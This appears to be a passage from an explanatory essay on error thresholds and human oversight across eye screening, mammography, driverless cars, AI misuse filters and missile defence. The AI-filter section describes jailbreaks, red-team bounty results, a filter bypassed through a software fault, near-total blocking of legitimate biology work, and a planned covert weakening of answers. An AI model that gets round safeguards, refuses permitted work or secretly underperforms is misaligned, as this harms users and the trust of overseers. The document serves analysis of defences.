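Rejecting cases can also cause problems, as Google found when it tried a similar program in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using it. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, while the program could in principle give one in ten minutes.

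The program's developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. The clinics told patients whose pictures were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and some wasted time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

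If a fifth of 1,000 patients had unusable photographs, those 200 would need a referral for that reason alone, far more than the 74 false alarms in the table. A program that rejects this many cases may be accurate on the rest and still save specialists little work.

The researchers kept the program the same but changed what happened after a rejection. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside medical records, so that only patients who needed to travel had to. In Chow's terms, this reduced the cost of referral from a day's travel and lost work to a few minutes of a specialist's time.

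Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. The Hospitalist reports a Temple University study in which 42.5% of the retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable. Specialty clinics with a trained photographer did better. The failure rate in the IDx-DR trial was only 3.9%, but this counted patients rather than individual photographs, and it was measured after repeated attempts and, for nearly a quarter of patients, eye drops.

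### Autonomous diagnosis in 2026

The FDA has cleared three systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics use it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients in total.

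A good trial of one screening system is poor evidence for a competitor, because products that do the same job can have very different error rates. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight European-approved systems on more than 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the systems' false positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. About 654 of every 1,000 people screened in England have no visible retinopathy, so at those rates the systems would wrongly flag between 28 and 402 of them.

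England also has less to gain than the United States from letting such software work alone. Its national screening service sends photographs to trained human graders, and about 83% of the people it invites take part. In the London test, the first human grader identified 96.4% of patients with the most dangerous form of the disease, while the programs identified between 95.8% and 99.5%. The software could save the health service an estimated £8 million to £10 million a year, but it would not lead to many more people being screened.

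British researchers have mostly studied the software as a first filter. Human graders check everyone it flags, and in one evaluation they also checked a random 10% of those it cleared. Checking that sample gives an estimate of how many cases the software misses. A clinic that never reviews the patients the software clears cannot make this estimate.

Autonomous diagnosis has also reached cancer screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Like IDx-DR, the software gives only the all-clear on its own. At least one radiologist still reads every other scan (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms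 are normal, so the software could take over a large share of the work.

### Mammography with radiologists in charge

The best-known trial of AI in breast screening was more cautious, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

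Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure.

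In cancer screening, researchers can measure some of the harm from a wrong all-clear by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. The IDx-DR trial compared the program with experts only once and did not follow the patients whose disease the program had missed.

But at least one radiologist read every Swedish mammogram, so the trial did not measure how many cancers the software would miss if it cleared scans by itself. Its good results cannot be credited to software working alone. Radiologists may have noticed tumours in scans with low risk scores, and anyone considering removing the radiologist would need to know how often that happened.

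The care patients would get without the software also differs. A Swedish woman who attends screening already has two specialists reading her scan, so autonomous software has to miss no more dangerous cancers than they do, or save enough of their time to make up for the extra misses. An American with diabetes who has skipped eye examinations for years may have nobody checking their eyes. A program that misses 13% of cases can still help that patient, provided someone treats the disease it finds.

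## Driverless cars: fatal errors weighed against human driving

A driverless car that fails to recognise a pedestrian may kill them within seconds, whereas a patient whose retinopathy goes unnoticed usually has time for another test. This seems to imply that a machine whose mistakes can kill should always have a human supervisor. That claim can be tested, because companies have run driverless cars on public roads both with a supervisor in the driver's seat and with nobody there.

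### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

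The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the category to help predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
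|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

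The sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away. But each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A program that had kept tracking her sideways movement could have predicted the collision even if it had classified her only as an unknown object.

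### The safeguards around the classifier

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the system would check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

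The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the brakes had responded instantly, braking at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

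Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

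That left the operator, who had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. While the car was moving on this trip, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

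Nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. She could respond to a warning but did not keep monitoring a car that nearly always drove itself. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The classifier's mistake was a false negative, and Uber had made such mistakes more dangerous by accepting a car that braked too rarely and relying on the operator to brake instead. Removing her still would not have made this car safer. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash, and it left Volvo's emergency braking on. The company told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

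### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash count, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

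| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts. They include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human figures as exact.

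The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but American law requires it to report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research group, made its own comparison. Its researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes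 per mile than human drivers.

The IIHS study covered nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives the results by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

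The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. This probably explains only a little of the difference in injury crashes between Waymo and human drivers, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to three or four deaths, though this is a rough guide because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes had been fatal, its death rate could be close to the human one despite the 95% reduction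 in the table. Three may also be an undercount, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

So few deaths are expected that a single unusual case can change the comparison. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include his death, although better driving by the Waymo might not have prevented it.

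Evidence from single cities is weaker still. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but average drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A driver no better than average would have none about 15% of the time.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Some of its cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

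The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, published Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so the fault would not appear in a table of injury crashes. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had been enough, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026,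 according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo that hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### The argument from fewer deaths

In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads. If cars that were only 10% safer had replaced every human driver, about 3,700 of them would have lived. By this reasoning, a rule that keeps such cars off the road until they are perfect, or until each has an attentive supervisor, leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled both options and found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people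 expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many thousands of deaths.

The argument undermines the claim that a system that can cause irreversible harm always needs a human supervisor. A death is equally irreversible when a human driver causes it, and nobody supervises most human drivers. Reversibility is therefore no reason to prefer a human driver to a driverless car, though it could be a reason to prefer a spam filter that keeps messages to one that deletes them. The choice between drivers depends on which kills fewer people and on how well the safeguards work. A supervisor is worth adding if they prevent deaths, but in Tempe, Uber weakened its other safeguards because it had a supervisor.

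For now, the argument that driverless cars are safer than human drivers is based on serious injuries, because deaths are too rare to compare. It is strong for city streets like those where Waymo has been driving, and much weaker elsewhere.

### Who bears the risk

A lower total number of deaths can hide a higher risk for some people. If driverless cars reduced a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 but raised the deaths of children near schools from 5 to 10, those children's parents could reasonably object. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and schoolchildren have no choice about encountering a Waymo. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts until it had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses, but the company declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

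So far, driverless cars do not seem to have shifted risk from passengers to people on the street. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers. Despite these averages, the cars could still be more dangerous near school buses. A city could ban them there at certain times and keep most of the benefit.

### Whether the average driver is a fair comparison

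The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an alert, sober driver in simulations. But it says it cannot calculate the crash rate of real drivers in that state, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

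The difference also remains when the human drivers have newer cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The comparison also depends on what a driverless taxi replaces. If it replaces a drunk driver's trip home, the safety benefit is larger than average. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the benefit may be smaller or disappear. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi drivers across different kinds of crash.

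### One error in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a faulty software release can make thousands of cars start misjudging school buses on the same day. Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo installed its school-bus update in the whole fleet within 12 days, and no campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers so quickly. Still, eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the update, while the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

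Waymo's average also combines many software versions, so it can hide a dangerous fault in the latest one. Suppose a new version caused 12 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the rate for human drivers. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cause a death about every four weeks, and it might take several deaths before anyone could be sure of the cause.

Developers therefore need to look for warning signs that are more common than deaths. Waymo discovered the first school-bus violation through its own monitoring; the police had not issued a citation. Releasing new software to a few cars first would also limit the harm from a fault, if those cars encounter the situations that trigger it.

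### Limits on roads and weather

Waymo's cars are classed as Level 4, meaning they drive without human help but only in certain places and conditions. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in it. The record also provides no evidence about freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Uber kept its test cars in Tempe off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but allowed them to drive at night.

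Waymo has tightened limits on where and when its cars drive after discovering faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a repair. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could correct the fault. Such limits reduce the danger quickly, but in both cases Waymo had already allowed the cars into conditions they could not handle.

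### The fallback stop

With nobody at the wheel, a Level 4 car has to handle its own failures by coming to a safe stop. This resembles the reject option in eye screening, except that the car must do something safe while it waits for help. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as in the example of a car halting on a busy motorway. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. Frequent needless stops should raise that rate, so the finding suggests that they are uncommon. However, the result comes from city streets, where a stopped car is less of a surprise than on a freeway.

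A person has time to help once the car has stopped safely, but not in the last second before a crash. That person can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

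Nobody was hurt, but the car would have been safer without the assistant's answer. Waymo could require its cars to stay put whenever their own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. A mistaken detection would then hold up traffic for a while, and a person on the scene could move the car.

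## Filters on AI models: when the missed case is the irreversible one

An AI model that can help a biologist develop a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get past this training with specially worded requests called jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore also run separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

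These filters act alone because no company could employ enough people to approve every answer. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and users would wait longer for answers they now get in seconds.

The company also has trouble finding out what the filter missed because a person who receives help with a weapon, unlike someone who receives spam, has no reason to report it.

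### A threshold close to zero

A filter on an AI model does more harm by letting a dangerous answer through than by blocking a harmless question, which is the reverse of filtering most email. A student whose question about enzymes sets off the filter can usually rephrase it, appeal or look in a textbook. But a company cannot take back an answer its model has already given, even if that answer helps someone start a deadly epidemic.

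The threshold formula from spam filtering, λ / (1 + λ), still applies, but λ is very small here. If missing a dangerous request is 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, λ is 1/999 and the threshold is 0.1%, compared with 99.9% for the strictest spam filters. The filter should then block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because its 0.2% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold.

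The formula also limits how much the filter should block. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, and ten of a million biology questions are dangerous. Blocking all million questions would prevent ten misses, which are as bad as 9,990 wrongful blocks, but it would wrongly block 999,990 questions. That would make sense only if a miss were about 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. A filter that caught nine of the ten dangerous questions would be worth using if it wrongly blocked fewer than 8,991 of the others, or about 0.9%. Even then, nearly all the people it blocked could be legitimate users.

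Most of the people a filter wrongly blocks would be biologists and chemists, because their ordinary questions look most like the dangerous ones. Some of the harm from blocking them is also hard to reverse. If a filter delays vaccine work by a month during an outbreak, people may die as a result.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and reword these automatically,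 add computer-generated jailbreaks and harmless material, and train the filters on the result. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

One classifier reads the request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

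The filters are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that building a weapon takes many difficult steps, and that a novice, who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, needs reliable and detailed answers to most of their questions. A universal jailbreak is therefore far more dangerous than an occasional harmful answer that gets past the filters.

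To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained such answers to all ten. The most successful participant got answers as detailed as the unprotected model's to six of the questions, across all of that person's reports.

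One report seemed to succeed at first. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more words or parts of words after each flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version to block information about chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on. It blocked over 95% of them, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

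These two results come from different filters. Skilled people spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that was too strict to use, while the usable filter faced only automated attacks, of which up to 5%, or as many as 280, succeeded.

Sharma and colleagues decided how many extra refusals they could accept, for example an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of everyday conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This avoids estimating the harm of a catastrophe, but it means that the number of dangerous requests the filter would miss depended on how many refusals users would tolerate, not on how much harm a miss could do.

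### Cheaper filters in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors to the old pair of classifiers. The first, an exchange classifier, judges an answer together with the request that led to it, since some answers are hard to interpret alone. It was harder to defeat than the pair but took 50% more compute to run.

The later systems save money by working in two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. This resembles the reject option in eye screening, with the larger classifier in place of the human expert. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, and the first only checks whether the exchange is about biology.

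In Anthropic's final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already produces as it writes and adds almost no computation. During a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
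|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

(The old pair is a later build of the 2025 design, tuned to refuse less than the original. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.)

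The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 24 per million with 95% confidence. That limit is higher than the rate measured for the old pair. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but testers learn from each failure and can reuse whatever works. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. For the earlier two-stage system, no paid tester found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the reward program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

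At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the imaginary service with 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them, which about 520 people could review at five minutes each. The reviewers would find many wrongful blocks, but any dangerous answers the filter had missed would be among the other 99.95 million exchanges.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biologists

Anthropic chose a much stricter setting when it released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The filters covered some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

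Individual users' experiences differ widely from that average. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work, though a novelist might never notice the filter. Anthropic justified this by citing its own tests, in which the model could give someone trying to make biological weapons significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Constantin explains that a narrower filter is difficult to build because legitimate research also uses pathogens and toxins. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

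A blocked question usually still got an answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was not capable enough to complete the most dangerous requests. This fallback makes a wrongful block less harmful, so it justifies an even lower threshold for blocking. It helps least with advanced research, where the difference between the two models matters most.

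In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through far more often, but Constantin notes that virology and toxicology remain restricted. Rephrasing a question is therefore little help to a virologist. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many additional dangerous requests get through under the new rules.

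Users can object to a block only if they know about it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users see a message when Fable 5 hands their request to a weaker model. For requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic instead planned to make the model itself less effective, with safeguards that would "not be visible to the user" (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work, and would have had no reason to appeal. Anthropic backtracked within two days of the launch (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

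### Withholding the model

Lowering the threshold of an inadequate filter only trades missed harmful requests for blocked legitimate ones. The company needs a better classifier and can keep the model off the market until it has one.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

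The same essay also announces a delay that, unlike the release pause, does not concern filters. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that this delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

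Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it. A company can launch a delayed model at any time, and in the meantime its customers miss only the new model's improvements over the old one. The company can also withdraw a model after release, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given.

The benefit of waiting depends on competitors. If another company sells an equally capable model with a weaker filter, people with bad intentions can use that one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause by one company may therefore protect the public for only a few months unless others follow. Amodei hopes they will, because job candidates and customers reward responsible companies, and he also wants legislation.

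### Vetted users and later review

A company can also offer vetted users the model without some of its filters. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic initially gave it to a small group of people who defend computer systems and run infrastructure, and planned a broader "trusted access" program.

Vetting users lowers the base rate of dangerous requests. Suppose a question from an unknown user has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1% blocks it. If account checks keep out nine in ten dangerous users and admit every legitimate one, the same question from a vetted user has about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous, and the filter can let it through. Real checks would turn away some legitimate users, probably including students and people at small laboratories, and would not stop someone who steals an approved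 user's password.

Reviewing accounts afterwards can reveal an intention that is not clear from a single exchange. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports one case in which Anthropic acted against users. The review cannot take back information the model has already given, but making a weapon takes much longer than reading an answer, so the authorities may still have time to act. But a mistaken report to the police could do lasting harm, as in the case of the father who photographed his son for a doctor.

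### The unknown harm of a miss

All these decisions depend on how bad a missed request is, and nobody can measure that. If no attack happens, the filter may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried. The model's abilities are also uncertain. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

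To estimate how much their filter would hinder an attacker, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the process had 20 steps and each required a detailed answer, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works for one step will probably work for others. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative rather than precise.

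To see how much the threshold depends on the missing number, suppose, with invented figures, that the catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, a refused request costs a legitimate user £10, and a fallback to a weaker model costs £1.

| Chance that one missed request leads to the catastrophe | Expected harm of a miss | Threshold if the system refuses | Threshold if it falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
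| 1 in 100 million | £10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 billion | £100 | 9.1% | 1.0% |

All three chances are tiny, and no experiment could tell them apart. Yet given the chance in the first row, a system that refuses requests could justifiably block every biology question in the earlier example, while given the chance in the last row, it should let through a question with a 9% chance of being dangerous.

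Someone who finds the three rows equally plausible might average their estimates of harm. The expected harm of a miss is then about £337,000 and the threshold for refusing is 0.003%, close to the most cautious row. This is a reason to be strict under uncertainty, but it also gives whoever proposes the highest estimate great influence over the threshold. If someone imagined a large enough disaster, the same calculation would justify blocking almost any question.

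Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that contested judgment calls about whether to block a release are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland would still let governments make them, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products in the public interest. People who disagree about the size of the harm can still agree that a better classifier is valuable.

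## Missile defence: automatic fire within narrow limits

Armed forces have long let some defensive weapons fire without waiting for a person's approval, because approval may come too late. A missed missile is obvious within seconds, unlike a dangerous request that slips past a company's filter, which may never be noticed. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a software timing error stopped a US Army Patriot air defence battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers (Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*).

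### Seconds to respond

If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second, the missile will hit in about 67 seconds. The ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. If ten such missiles arrive together, a person who must approve every shot has less than seven seconds for each.

A ballistic missile falls much faster and more steeply than an airliner descends, so a simple program can usually tell them apart. Few civilians are near a warship at sea or a remote military base, so a mistaken shot there is less likely to kill a civilian.

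The ICRC cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and 50 only helped a person recognise targets. The 49 include air defences, systems that protect tanks from incoming projectiles, and some "loitering" weapons that circle until they detect an enemy radar.

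According to the ICRC, none of the weapons in use in 2019 attacked people without a person's authorisation. They attacked objects and vehicles, mostly to protect ships, bases or territory. Armed forces used them where the risk to civilians was lower than in towns. Operators usually switched on the automatic mode only for limited periods, and most of the systems stayed in one place. A person watched almost all of them and could intervene.

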